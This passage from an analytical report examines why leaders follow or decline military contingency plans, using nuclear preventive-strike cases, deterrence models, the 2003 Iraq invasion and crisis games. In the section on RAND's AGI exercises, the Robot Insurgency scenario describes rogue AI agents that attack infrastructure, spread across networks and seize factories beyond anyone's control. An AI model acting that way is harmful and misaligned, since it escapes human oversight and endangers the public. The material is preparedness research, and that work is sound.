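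The risks of attacking had changed more clearly. In 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and had destroyed some of Iran's air defences. It attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. Iran fired back, mainly at Tel Aviv. American University's *Nuclear Weapons and the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025) recounts that American aircraft dropped "bunker buster" bombs on Iran's nuclear sites on 22 June. The BESA Center, an Israeli institute sympathetic to the campaign, thinks Israel's early success influenced Trump by letting him join at little risk to American lives.

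In *The Trump Doctrine on Nuclear Nonproliferation Is Born*, Kroenig calls this the first American strike on the nuclear facilities of a country the United States was not at war with. That is right only if the strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 count as part of the Gulf War.

Trump and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, claimed that the attack had ended Iran's nuclear ambitions. CSIS's *The Evening* notes that they were disputing a more cautious American intelligence report, and that international inspectors were also cautious. The Arms Control Association, which opposed the strikes, still expected the main enrichment sites to be out of action for "quite some time". The bigger uncertainty was the uranium Iran had already enriched, which it could have moved or buried. In early 2026 the association's *Trump's Chaotic and Reckless Iran Nuclear Policy* described the main enrichment and conversion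 plants as damaged or apparently idle, but still called on Iran to account for its nuclear material and centrifuge workshops.

By then the two governments were negotiating again. On 26 February Iran reportedly made an offer closer to the enrichment pause the Association had recommended. The United States and Israel attacked before the end of the month. Compact's *The End of the Non Proliferation Paradigm* describes this second campaign, Operation Epic Fury, as air, sea and ground strikes. The war was much broader than the American raid of 2025, and Iran's retaliation extended to data centres.

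The 2026 attack is a weaker example of a preventive strike on a nuclear programme, because the campaign had other aims and the enrichment plants were already damaged. More bombing of those plants could add little delay, and the uranium and expertise were harder to destroy. Compact reports that the nuclear issue featured prominently in recent negotiations, so force does not seem to have settled it.

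### Comparing the cases

| Case and decision | Targets | Target's ability to retaliate | Confidence in intelligence | Diplomatic alternative | Leader's prior beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–50: refused | Dozens of cities | High: could overrun Western Europe | Low | Containment | Truman later said he had rejected preventive war |
| China, 1963–64: refused | Several sites, not all known | Moderate: Taiwan and US bases | Low, and wrong about the bomb's fuel | Joint pressure with Moscow, which refused | Kennedy alarmed, Johnson less so |
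| China, 1969: threatened, not ordered | Several sites | High: nuclear weapons and a huge army | Unclear | Border talks | Unclear |
| Kahuta, 1980s: refused | One main plant | High: war and raids on Indian sites | Fairly high | Later agreement not to attack nuclear sites | Both Gandhis willing to consider force |
| North Korea, 1994: refused or overtaken | One main complex | High: Seoul within artillery range | High on the site, lower on the plutonium | Agreed Framework | Clinton willing to consider force |
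| Osiraq, 1981: ordered | One reactor | Low: Iraq was fighting Iran | High on the reactor, disputed on its purpose | Pressure on France; inspections | Begin feared another Holocaust |
| Al-Kibar, 2007: Bush refused, Olmert ordered | One reactor | Moderate against Israel, lower against the US | High on the reactor, low on a weapons programme | Exposure and a demand to dismantle it | Olmert saw a grave threat to Israel; Bush feared proliferation but doubted the case |
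| Iran, June 2025: ordered | Several sites, one inside a mountain | Moderate: missiles, but weakened allies | High on the sites, disputed on intent | Talks under way | Netanyahu had long urged force; Trump opposed both an Iranian bomb and long wars |
| Iran, February 2026: ordered | Damaged plants, unlocated material, many other targets | Moderate | Low on the material | Iran's reported offer of 26 February | As in 2025 |

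The retaliation leaders expected separates the orders from the refusals better than the number of targets or the lack of a diplomatic alternative. No leader who ordered an attack expected the target to start a war on the scale feared in Korea or South Asia. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no such effect in their statistics, but they did not separate considering an attack from carrying one out. Al-Kibar is an exception, because Bush refused to attack it and Olmert ordered the attack, even though Bush had less to fear from Syria. The number of targets fits less well because Iran was attacked despite having several sites, while Kahuta and Yongbyon were single sites that nobody attacked. Diplomacy also fits less well, since Israel and the United States attacked Iran in the middle of negotiations.

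### Do leaders' beliefs explain the difference?

The political scientist Rachel Whitlark thinks that whether leaders order an attack on a nuclear programme depends largely on who is in office, and she gives more weight to the leader's outlook than to institutions. Her *All Options on the Table* examines decisions by American presidents from Kennedy to George W. Bush and by Israeli prime ministers including Begin and Yitzhak Rabin. Georgia Tech quotes her as saying that the argument she first tested on presidents "travels very well" to Israel, where prime ministers have wide latitude in such decisions.

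Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, describes and criticises an earlier, 2017 version of the theory, which separates considering force from using it and concentrates on when leaders consider it. According to that version, leaders take office with views on whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war more likely and whether the particular country could be deterred once it had them. A leader who is optimistic about both is unlikely even to ask for military options. A pessimist will ask for them and may go on to use them.

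Whitlark's main test is the change from Kennedy to Johnson, when the threat from China stayed largely the same. Kennedy had long feared that new arsenals would lead to catastrophe, and he did not think Mao could be deterred. Whitlark classes Johnson as a "weak optimist" who believed in the deterrent power of nuclear weapons. Kennedy had asked for attack plans, but Johnson let China's nuclear test go ahead.

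Volpe finds this mostly persuasive but raises several objections. Johnson did not need to order studies, because Kennedy's were already arriving. He may have considered them and concluded that it was too late. After the Chinese test, he appointed a committee that examined, among other things, the use of force against China's nuclear sites. He also went on to champion the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is odd for an optimist. Optimists also seem to have been rare among American policymakers, so optimism can't explain why so few attacks took place. Under George H. W. Bush, officials known for their pessimism would not consider force against North Korea because even discussing it might have spoiled their diplomacy.

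The comparison between Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson is good evidence that beliefs affect how eagerly a leader asks for plans, but much weaker evidence that Kennedy would have carried one out. The files that Burr and Richelson use show that on 15 September 1964 Johnson approved an approach to Moscow that could have included "a possible agreement to cooperate in preventive military action", which looks very much like considering force. Unlike Kennedy, he knew, or could have known, that the air plan needed a large number of sorties and what Robert Johnson's finished study said about the costs. An election was also weeks away, and the president was trying to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Kennedy never had to decide with a test tower already standing at Lop Nur, and he had shown doubts of his own about the commando raid.

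The change of leader in Israel is not a clean test either. Rabin left office in 1977 without attacking Iraq's programme. Begin attacked it in 1981, but by then the reactor was close to starting up. George W. Bush is also a difficult case. Whitlark's 2017 article lists him as not having considered force against Syria, yet he wrote that the mission would be straightforward, which suggests somebody had assessed it for him. He had also invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons that turned out not to exist, so his trust in the intelligence probably changed more between then and 2007 than his fear of proliferation did.

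Iran allows the opposite test, because the leaders stayed the same and their decisions changed. Netanyahu called for action against Iran's programme more than a decade before he ordered it. Trump did not attack Iran's nuclear sites in his first term but did so twice in his second, although Compact describes his insistence that Iran must never have a bomb as the one constant of his presidency on this issue. He said in a later interview, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *From Bombing Iran to Negotiating Trump Explains His Red Line*, that Iran would have used a bomb "within the first week". Under Whitlark's theory, he counts as a pessimist who doubted that Iran could be deterred, and the theory rightly predicts that he would consider force. It can't explain why he waited until 2025, when Israel had already reduced the risk.

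But Trump also ran for office promising no "forever wars" and suggesting that he would put diplomacy before military adventures, according to CISSM's *On Iran, Trump's No Change Agent*. His earlier statements therefore gave good support for predicting either decision.

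## Why do leaders set plans aside or follow them?

Fear of retaliation and leaders' beliefs about nuclear weapons partly explain who ordered preventive strikes. But they explain little about the use of plans in general, and a good explanation also has to cover the leaders who followed their plans. Scholars have proposed several explanations. In some, an unused plan is a failure, and in others it is what we should usually expect from a sensible leader.

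### Organisational routines

The best-known account is by the political scientist Graham Allison, who published it as an article in 1969 and as the book *Essence of Decision* in 1971. People tend to explain a government's action as if one person had compared the options and picked the best. Allison called this the rational actor model and added two others. One of these starts from the fact that governments act through large organisations. An army can move a million men only if thousands of people follow procedures they practised before the crisis. Leaders choose from these practised operations. They can make small changes to one, but the organisation cannot build a new one in a week.

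If Allison is right, leaders will follow a plan when the organisation has nothing else ready, as in Germany in 1914. They will refuse the only operation available if it is much bigger than the one they want, as in France in 1936. In Allison's account of the Cuban missile crisis, civilians asked about a small strike on the missiles, and the Air Force, which already had plans for attacking Cuba, offered a huge one.

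Orders may also fail when they conflict with a routine. In late November 1941 Washington warned its Pacific commanders that war was near, and General Douglas MacArthur ordered the heavy bombers in the Philippines to a safer airfield. About half had moved when Japanese aircraft caught the rest on the ground, some nine hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Allison thought the army had kept doing what it knew how to do, which was reinforcing the islands. Nobody had decided against protecting the bombers, so the case would not appear in a count of leaders' decisions.

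Specialists have criticised Allison's models. Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the models' internal logic in *Rethinking Allison's Models* and concluded that all three need substantial reformulation. Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the 1999 revised edition of Allison's book still does not explain that crisis. For contingency plans, the main weakness is that routines explain which options a leader has but not which one he chooses. Tsar Nicholas cancelled general mobilisation one evening in 1914 and ordered it the next day, although his generals and plans had not changed.

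In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen tested organisation theory against balance-of-power theory, which holds that states respond mainly to threats from other states. He used both to explain the military doctrines (the agreed principles about how to fight, from which planners work) of France, Britain and Germany between the wars. Balance-of-power theory proved more useful. A likely reason is that frightened politicians interfere. In the late 1930s British ministers put fighters ahead of bombers, against the air staff's wishes, and in 1940 the air force fought largely the battle that its fighter and radar system was designed for.

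Posen's explanation of peacetime doctrine suggests that a plan will suit a leader best if the leader worried about the danger early enough to argue with the planners. Applying this to decisions in a crisis is an extrapolation, but it would help explain why plans written in quiet years, with little political guidance, so often disappoint the leaders who inherit them.

### Soldiers and civilians

Officers write most war plans and civilians decide whether to use them, so a plan may reflect a view of the drawbacks of fighting that the leader does not share. In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises*, Betts examined twenty American decisions about whether to intervene and ten about whether to escalate. Scholars usually conclude from his work that officers were no more eager than civilians to enter a fight, but that once fighting began they wanted to use more force and use it sooner. Presidents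 also found it harder to overrule military advice against using force than advice in favour of it.

*Military Influence And the Post-Vietnam Use of Force* (1989) describes a similar pattern in the cases after 1973. Senior officers were neither the most warlike nor the most commanding voices, but they had considerable influence once the discussion turned to how to use force.

A president can decline a plan even when everyone involved has been reasonable. An officer who thinks half-measures get soldiers killed will write a plan for a large force, and a president who wants to make a point without starting a war will ask for something smaller. In 1954, for example, General Ridgway's warning about ground troops made the proposed air strike in Indochina look like the start of another Korean War. In 1962, the Joint Chiefs pressed for an attack on Cuba throughout the missile crisis, which is consistent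 with the claim that officers prefer large forces but not with the idea that they are cautious.

American officers may also be unusual. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, ran the first quantitative test of the idea that soldiers are more careful than civilians about using force. He found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start conflicts. He suggests that officers' caution may depend on civilian oversight, since an officer whose civilian superiors will punish him for a botched operation has a good reason to warn against it. Sechser compared kinds of government, not advisers within one government, so he does not contradict Betts. But his result does mean that the American record is a poor guide to what leaders would do in a state without civilian oversight of the military.

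### Triggers that do not fit the event

Planners cannot prepare for everything, so they settle on a few standard scenarios. In the 1960s the US Air Force's tactical command trained mainly to fight enemy aircraft, although American troops in Vietnam were more likely to need it to attack ground targets near them. When the real event differs from the scenario, the plan may not apply unless someone adapts it, and sometimes may not apply at all.

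In September 2001, American air defence had a procedure for responding to hijackings. The official commission of inquiry later found that it was based on the assumptions that controllers would be able to identify the hijacked aircraft, that there would be time to pass requests up through two chains of command, and that the hijackers would not use the plane as a weapon. All three assumptions proved wrong on 11 September. Officers improvised, and no fighter reached any of the four aircraft before it crashed. Planners for Berlin were similarly surprised in 1961, because they had prepared for a blocked road into the city and East Germany closed the border instead.

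Such mismatches are only partly bad luck. Rivals try to stay below the triggers they know about, as Gleckler argued, so the events that do occur tend to be the ones the plan suits least. If this explanation is right, we would expect leaders to follow plans more often when the trigger is a plain fact that a rival cannot avoid or disguise. The U-2 shot down over Cuba is a counterexample, because it matched the agreed trigger almost perfectly and Kennedy still held back. A leader who does not want to act can also use a poor fit as an excuse, just as they can use weak intelligence.

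### Costs that become clear only in the crisis

The danger of a wider war may take up only one sentence in a planning paper, but it is the main thing on the leader's mind in the crisis. The planners may have written the paper years earlier, and they did not have to answer for the result. They often could not consult allies because they were keeping the plan secret from those allies.

Leaders may not have seen the plan. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, gave civilian officials as little access as it could to the national plan for nuclear war. Political leaders also do not normally study detailed war plans, so a president may learn what an operation involves the same week he has to decide on it.

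This explanation fits the record of nuclear strikes quite well, since leaders mostly held back where they expected heavy retaliation. It also fits Indochina, where Eisenhower's conditions for acting revealed how little support Britain would give. But the costs are sometimes known before the decision. General LeMay set out the risks of attacking China in April 1963, more than a year before Johnson decided against it. Who has to take responsibility in a crisis may matter more than what the crisis reveals.

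Leaders also do not always see the objections in time. In the autumn of 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. British ministers had expected the United States to tolerate the invasion, but it withheld financial help while the pound was under pressure, and Britain agreed to a ceasefire within two days of the first landings. The operation had been put together only that summer, so it was not a contingency plan, but it shows that leaders in a crisis can misjudge what their allies will accept.

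### Plans written for an audience

Some organisations write plans mainly to reassure other people. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls these "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable*. His examples include plans for rebuilding society after a nuclear war, evacuating huge numbers of people after a reactor meltdown and cleaning up enormous oil spills. The planners had little or no experience of such disasters, but promised they could carry out the plans.

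The Alaskan oil industry's plan is the most instructive, because it contains figures. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, a commentary on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, Clarke recounts that the industry claimed to be able to deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons. In one calculation it accounted for 4,000 barrels as follows:

| What would happen to the oil | Barrels |
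|---|---|
| Weathering and evaporation | 400 |
| Skimmers would collect it from the water | 1,000 |
| Dispersal | 1,000 |
| Crews would recover it from the shore | 1,500 |
| Left to disperse naturally | 100 |

Skimmers and shore crews would thus recover 2,500 barrels, or 62.5 percent. Clarke would call 20 percent a success, and he wrote that nobody had achieved even that on open water. The planners took assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed waters, where a clean-up can work, and applied them almost unchanged to a very large spill. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons off Alaska, and the clean-up recovered only a small part of the oil.

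Electricity companies did much the same with nuclear accidents. Guillén (2001), in a review of the book, explains that they borrowed from their plans for storms and floods, which they dealt with often and understood well. Treating a rare disaster as a bigger version of a common one let them present something deeply uncertain as an acceptable risk. The results of such planning could be absurd. In the early 1980s, members of a congressional committee examining the US Postal Service's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war asked who would be left to write or read letters.

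Clarke thinks such documents come out of conflicts among companies, regulators, local governments, courts and protesters, each of which wants something in writing, and are not simply invented by a few powerful people to deceive the public. They do not always reassure people either. The owners of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, which Clarke and Perrow studied, never got it into commercial operation, partly because the local authorities did not believe that anyone could evacuate the area. Clarke and Perrow argue that unrealistic plans also stop organisations from learning. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, extends the point to the reports that follow a disaster. Officials often write these to prove that they have done something, so a revised plan is not necessarily better than the one it replaces.

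Guillén complains that Clarke never quite decides whether these plans have no effect or make matters worse. Guillén suspects they do harm, because people who think they have an effective plan may take less care to prevent accidents. He also points out that Clarke describes several disasters in which realistic planning did help.

Governments also use military plans to deter enemies, reassure allies and justify budgets, and a plan written to serve all these purposes may not be much use to a commander. The allied plans for Berlin, for example, were vague about nuclear weapons, which allowed several governments to agree to them without settling what they would do.

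Clarke's cases differ from most of the military ones in that no leader declines to use the plan. People responding to an oil spill usually try to carry it out, and it fails because the equipment or technique does not work. A plan written to reassure can therefore count as "carried out" under the definitions used here and still be worthless, so a high rate of execution does not by itself show good planning.

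### When leaving a plan unused is the right decision

A plan can be a good investment even if leaders almost never use it. Suppose a plan costs 1 unit to write and maintain, and the crisis it is for has a 10 percent chance of happening. Acting is the best choice in only 20 percent of such crises, and is then worth 200 units more than not acting. The chance that the leader uses the plan is therefore 2 percent (20 percent of 10 percent), and the plan's expected value is 4 units (2 percent of 200), or four times its cost.

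Suppose a government has fifty such plans for fifty unrelated dangers and spends 50 units on them. On average, it faces five crises, acts in one and gains 200 units. In that case, 45 plans are never triggered, and the leader declines four and carries out one. An outsider reading the files might think the government makes too many plans and is too timid to use them, even though every decision was correct.

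The example rests on some generous assumptions. The leader always recognises the crises in which acting is best. Without the plan, he could not act at all. Having the plan does not make the crisis more or less likely, and never tempts him to act when he should not. Changing these assumptions one at a time gives quite different results:

| Assumption | Expected value after the cost of 1 |
|---|---|
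| The original example | +3 |
| The leader misses half the crises in which he should act | +1 |
| Without a plan he could improvise and still gain 150 | 0 |
| He also acts in a quarter of the other crises, losing 150 each time | 0 |

The last row is the most worrying. The leader acts wrongly only 2 percent of the time, as often as he acts rightly, but the losses cancel the plan's whole net benefit. If the loss from those mistakes were 300 instead of 150, the government would be better off without the plan.

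A low rate of execution is weak evidence of either bad planning or timid leadership, as these numbers illustrate. Because the numbers are invented, they cannot show that real leaders chose correctly which plans to decline. To tell a wise refusal from a timid one, historians have to judge what would have happened if the leader had acted. They can sometimes do this, as with the weak German force in the Rhineland, but usually they cannot.

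### Threats that are not worth carrying out

The example so far leaves out the rival. Many plans are meant to stop a rival from doing something, and a leader's freedom not to carry out such a plan is a serious drawback.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem central to the theory of deterrence. A government may gain a lot by threatening to punish a rival, because a rival that believes the threat will behave and the government won't have to carry it out. Once the rival has defied the threat, however, punishing it means spending money and losing lives, and may not undo what it has done. A leader who looks only at the future will then prefer not to punish it. A rival that expects this will not believe the threat.

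Deterrence can work even if the rival is not certain that punishment will follow. Suppose the rival would gain 10 units from defiance, even if it is punished, and lose 40 from punishment. If it puts the chance of punishment at *p*, its expected gain is 10 − 40*p*. This is negative only when *p* is above 25 percent, so the rival must believe that the chance of punishment is higher than that to be deterred.

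The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the punishment also took away the rival's gain, as a fully successful strike on a weapons programme would, the rival's expected payoff from defiance would be 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, and the threshold would fall to 20 percent. If defiance were worth 30 to the rival and it still kept the gain, the threshold would be 75 percent. If it valued that gain at more than 40, it would defy even a threat that was certain to be carried out.

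Together, the two examples show why one plan may not serve both purposes. The leader in the earlier example acts only in the 20 percent of crises where acting is best. If the crisis is a rival's defiance, a rival that knows the leader's habits will put the chance of punishment at 20 percent, below the 25 percent needed to deter it, and will go ahead. To deter it, the leader has to convince it that he would also act in some crises where acting would be a mistake. If this works, the crisis does not happen and he never has to keep his promise. Otherwise, he has to either make the mistake or admit that he was bluffing. Nixon was in roughly this position in the autumn of 1969, as his deadline to Hanoi approached.

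Schelling's remedy was for leaders to restrict their own choices in advance. They can make a promise so publicly that backing down would be humiliating, or station troops where an attacker would have to kill them. Pre-delegation similarly leaves less for the leader to decide. Schelling also saw that a leader who would never deliberately order the worst outcome can still threaten to start something that might escalate beyond his control. With a threshold of 25 percent, a moderate risk of that kind may be enough.

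All these methods make it harder for the leader to hold back when the trigger was a false alarm or circumstances have changed, which is when the right to decline is most valuable. They also deter a rival only if the rival knows about them.

### When a plan makes action more likely: Iraq, 2001–03

Leaders who want to do something after a shock can also take up a proposal that already exists. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the example people most often think of.

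Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors through much of the 1990s, and the inspectors left in 1998. From 1997 a group of conservative foreign-policy writers and former officials argued publicly for removing Saddam Hussein, and in 1998 Congress made his removal a stated aim of American policy. But George W. Bush ran for president in 2000 on a "humble" foreign policy. His administration was divided when it took office, and an invasion was unlikely.

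After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bush asked more than once whether Iraq had been involved, and his officials found no good evidence that it had. But Vice President Dick Cheney and others now feared that terrorists might get chemical or biological weapons from a hostile state. People who had already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein could present their old proposal as an answer to this new danger. In November Bush asked his defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, about the war plan for Iraq. The plan on file, 1003-98, needed roughly 400,000 troops. Rumsfeld thought it slow and out of date, and over the next year the commanders produced versions that needed fewer troops and less time.

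This work probably made the war more likely. Each version made an invasion look cheaper and more definite than the alternatives, such as longer inspections, which had no end date. Preparing to invade also created pressure to go ahead. When inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, the United States was already building up forces in the region. It could not keep a large army waiting there for long, and bringing it home with Saddam Hussein still in power would have looked like a defeat. The invasion began in March 2003, before the inspectors had finished. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

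It is less clear that the war plan itself drew the leaders in. American officers kept plans for war with Iraq throughout the 1990s, but President Clinton never ordered an invasion. The officers responsible for the plan were not pushing for war either. *Choosing your battles* (Feaver and Gelpi, 2011) notes that top military officials appeared reluctant to use force, while the most hawkish voices in government were civilians who had never served. The political proposal probably mattered more, and it had powerful supporters in office when the attacks came. This explanation is close to Allison's third model, in which policy results from bargaining among officials with different aims and unequal power. The military plan made the proposal feasible once Rumsfeld had got the plan changed to suit him.

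The government's other plans for Iraq support this reading. In 2002 the State Department brought together Iraqi exiles and experts for the Future of Iraq Project, a study of how to govern the country after Saddam Hussein. The Pentagon, which ran the occupation, made little use of it. The same leaders who had taken up a plan for the invasion neglected the work on its aftermath. That work would have drawn attention to the costs of a war they had largely decided on, and it came from a department that had been more cautious about fighting.

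Iraq does not fit any of the five outcomes used here to classify plans. Leaders ordered the operation in altered form, but Iraq had not attacked anyone since 1991 in a way that would have set off a war plan, and the weapons cited to justify the invasion did not exist. An execution rate that counts only decisions made after a trigger has occurred leaves out this kind of error, in which leaders act on a plan without its trigger. In the numerical example, this error could make a plan worse than having none.

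## What do crisis games show about these decisions?

None of the leaders described so far faced a rival close to AGI or an AI system out of control, but officials and experts have played through such crises, and many nuclear ones, in crisis games. The organisers of a game write a fictional scenario, assign players the roles of officials and brief them as if the events were real. The players argue about what to do and reach a decision or recommendation. The organisers then announce what happened next, sometimes in response to the players' choices and sometimes from a script, and the players decide again. Most games end with a discussion in which the players explain their choices.

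Researchers value the players' discussions in crisis games because officials in a real crisis seldom record their reasons so fully. Governments also release these discussions more readily than records of real crises. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, notes that the secret parts of American game files tend to be data on weapons, not what the players said to one another.

The obvious weakness of crisis games is that nobody dies when a player orders an air strike. This may make players bolder than real leaders, or more cautious if they want to look responsible in front of their colleagues, so even the direction of the error is uncertain. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are", referring to games that Thomas Schelling had designed for American officials. McNaughton could judge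 whether the arguments in the games sounded like those in the crisis, but not whether the players would have made the same choices with lives at stake.

### Nuclear weapons in American games, 1958–72

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used declassified and other archival records of 26 American games to study why no leader has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Senior political and military figures took part, and some, such as McGeorge Bundy, also advised presidents in real crises. The opponent had nuclear weapons in only some of the games. The players usually decided against a nuclear attack.

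Pauly then looked for the reasons they gave. Ludvik's review of the article reports the counts:

| Reason for holding back | Games in which players gave it | Games in which it was the only reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence: the enemy might retaliate or the war might escalate | 12 | 5 |
| Practicality: nuclear weapons had no military use that conventional ones lacked | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation: other countries would condemn the United States | 8 | 0 |
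| Ethics: using them would be wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Precedent: others might then use them too | 1 | 0 |

Players often gave more than one reason, so some games are counted more than once. Ludvik gives the figure for ethics as two in another passage, but on either figure, few players talked as if a moral taboo on nuclear weapons was holding them back. The others may still have felt one. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of 1950s games at RAND, the American research organisation, reports that many of the staff had fled or lived through the Second World War and did not take nuclear war lightly. People like that might express a moral objection as a practical one.

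Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In a 1972 game called Epsilon, for example, players said that nuclear weapons had no real role in the limited action they faced, and that nobody could promise the conflict would not escalate. Pauly classified this as deterrence, although it also fits practicality.

Ludvik also complains that the article says little about the scenarios. It describes the first game, Polex I, only as a "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stayed out, it is not surprising that nobody used nuclear weapons. The trigger for a nuclear plan may not have occurred in some of the 26 games, so they cannot all be counted as refusals. A game called Detex is better evidence, because its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as they could. The players still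 did not see how using them would deter further attacks.

The results of crisis games depend a good deal on who plays. Undergraduates at Stanford played similar games in the 1960s and were much less cautious than the officials. Players' expectations may matter too. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, how people at RAND in the 1950s thought about nuclear weapons depended partly on whether they saw nuclear war as possible, probable or almost inevitable.

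### Vietnam and the Sigma games

Officials can adopt a policy even after seeing it fail in a game. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs' war-gaming staff ran two games on Vietnam, Sigma I in April and Sigma II in September. The players in September included Bundy and Generals LeMay and Wheeler. The American side put growing pressure on North Vietnam, including bombing, to make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The players acting for North Vietnam sent more men south instead of giving in, and the American side was drawn into a larger war.

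In February 1965, after an attack on an American base at Pleiku, Bundy recommended regular bombing of North Vietnam. He put the chance of success between 25 and 75 percent and argued that the bombing would be worthwhile even if it failed. President Johnson began a sustained campaign in March, and the first American combat battalions landed the same month. In 1964 the Pentagon had drawn up plans for bombing the North, and Johnson carried them out in altered form, more gradually than the Joint Chiefs wanted.

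It is hard to show how much weight anyone gave the games. Bundy had some reason to discount them, since the players who refused to give in were Americans guessing how leaders in Hanoi would behave. The games also offered him no better policy. Johnson's advisers expected South Vietnam to collapse if the United States did nothing, and a game in which bombing failed did not remove that fear.

Nobody used nuclear weapons in Sigma I, and the only reason the players gave for this was practicality. They were willing to use conventional force, so Pauly's games are evidence of restraint with nuclear weapons but not with force in general.

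### RAND's exercises on AGI

RAND has run by far the largest series of games on advanced AI, the "Day After AGI" exercises. By about October 2025 it had held 52 sessions on nine scenarios, according to Girven, who said they were meant for preparedness, not prediction. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

A session normally takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players hear a briefing, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually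 for the worse, and they advise again.

Nobody plays the president in these games, which matters because in many of the historical cases the advisers favoured one course and the leader chose another. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first wanted an air strike on Cuba, for instance, and a game that stopped with their advice would have suggested that the United States was about to attack.

#### Robot Insurgency

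Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four game sessions that began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

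Current or former senior officials filled seven of the 50 places in these sessions, other government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the remaining 33. The mix ranged from a session with only one person from government to one made up entirely of current and former officials.

In the first turn, the players disagreed about who had attacked, and their advice depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to act before China could move against Taiwan. If a terrorist group was responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. The players also leaned towards more aggressive action when they feared further attacks. They could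 agree on some steps whoever was responsible, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In the two sessions that discussed the public's role, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought the emergency was serious enough to justify this, but others feared that crowds would wreck equipment the country needed.

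#### The games about China

Two other scenarios are closer to a decision about whether to stop a rival's AI programme. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions. The players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached it already and asks the government for support.

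The players disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were prepared to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Their positions depended largely on what each player meant by AGI and on whether they believed the company's claims, which they could not quickly check.

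Players in the Cyber Surprise exercise were more openly aggressive. RAND ran six sessions of it in 2025 and published its report in March 2026. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about the report, describes a scenario in which China has built an AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs software weaknesses. As a result, American spies are losing their access to Chinese networks. Within a week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telephone networks, and disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China but does not prove it is responsible.

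Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use American access while they still had it. Others suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They proposed these actions even though they admitted knowing little about what LING MAO could do or how advanced comparable American systems were. The attacks might also have come from a third party or from an AI acting without Chinese orders.

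#### Pandemics and unrest

Players argued less about whether to attack when the scenario had no single opponent. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In its scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to make similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it, whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them, and what should count as grounds for escalation. They most wanted better biological surveillance and earlier warning.

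RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions up to April 2026. In the games, China stirs up American anger about AI and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players struggled to work out who was doing what in time to respond.

### Did the players have a plan?

In these exercises, players chose among options that their staffs presented during the crisis. This report does not count such options as contingency plans, so the exercises cannot show whether officials would carry out a plan they had inherited. They do show that officials and experts wished they had one. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted a plan to find compromised machines, track them and shut them down, but believed the United States had neither thought one through nor built the means to carry it out.

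This finding is less independent than it looks, because one of RAND's three research questions was which playbooks the players thought somebody should write, and notetakers recorded playbooks that the discussion only implied. Under those conditions, any group facing an unfamiliar disaster would probably produce a list of playbooks. The more convincing evidence is that the players got stuck on specific questions, such as whether the government could shut down robots and vehicles selectively and which infrastructure to disconnect first.

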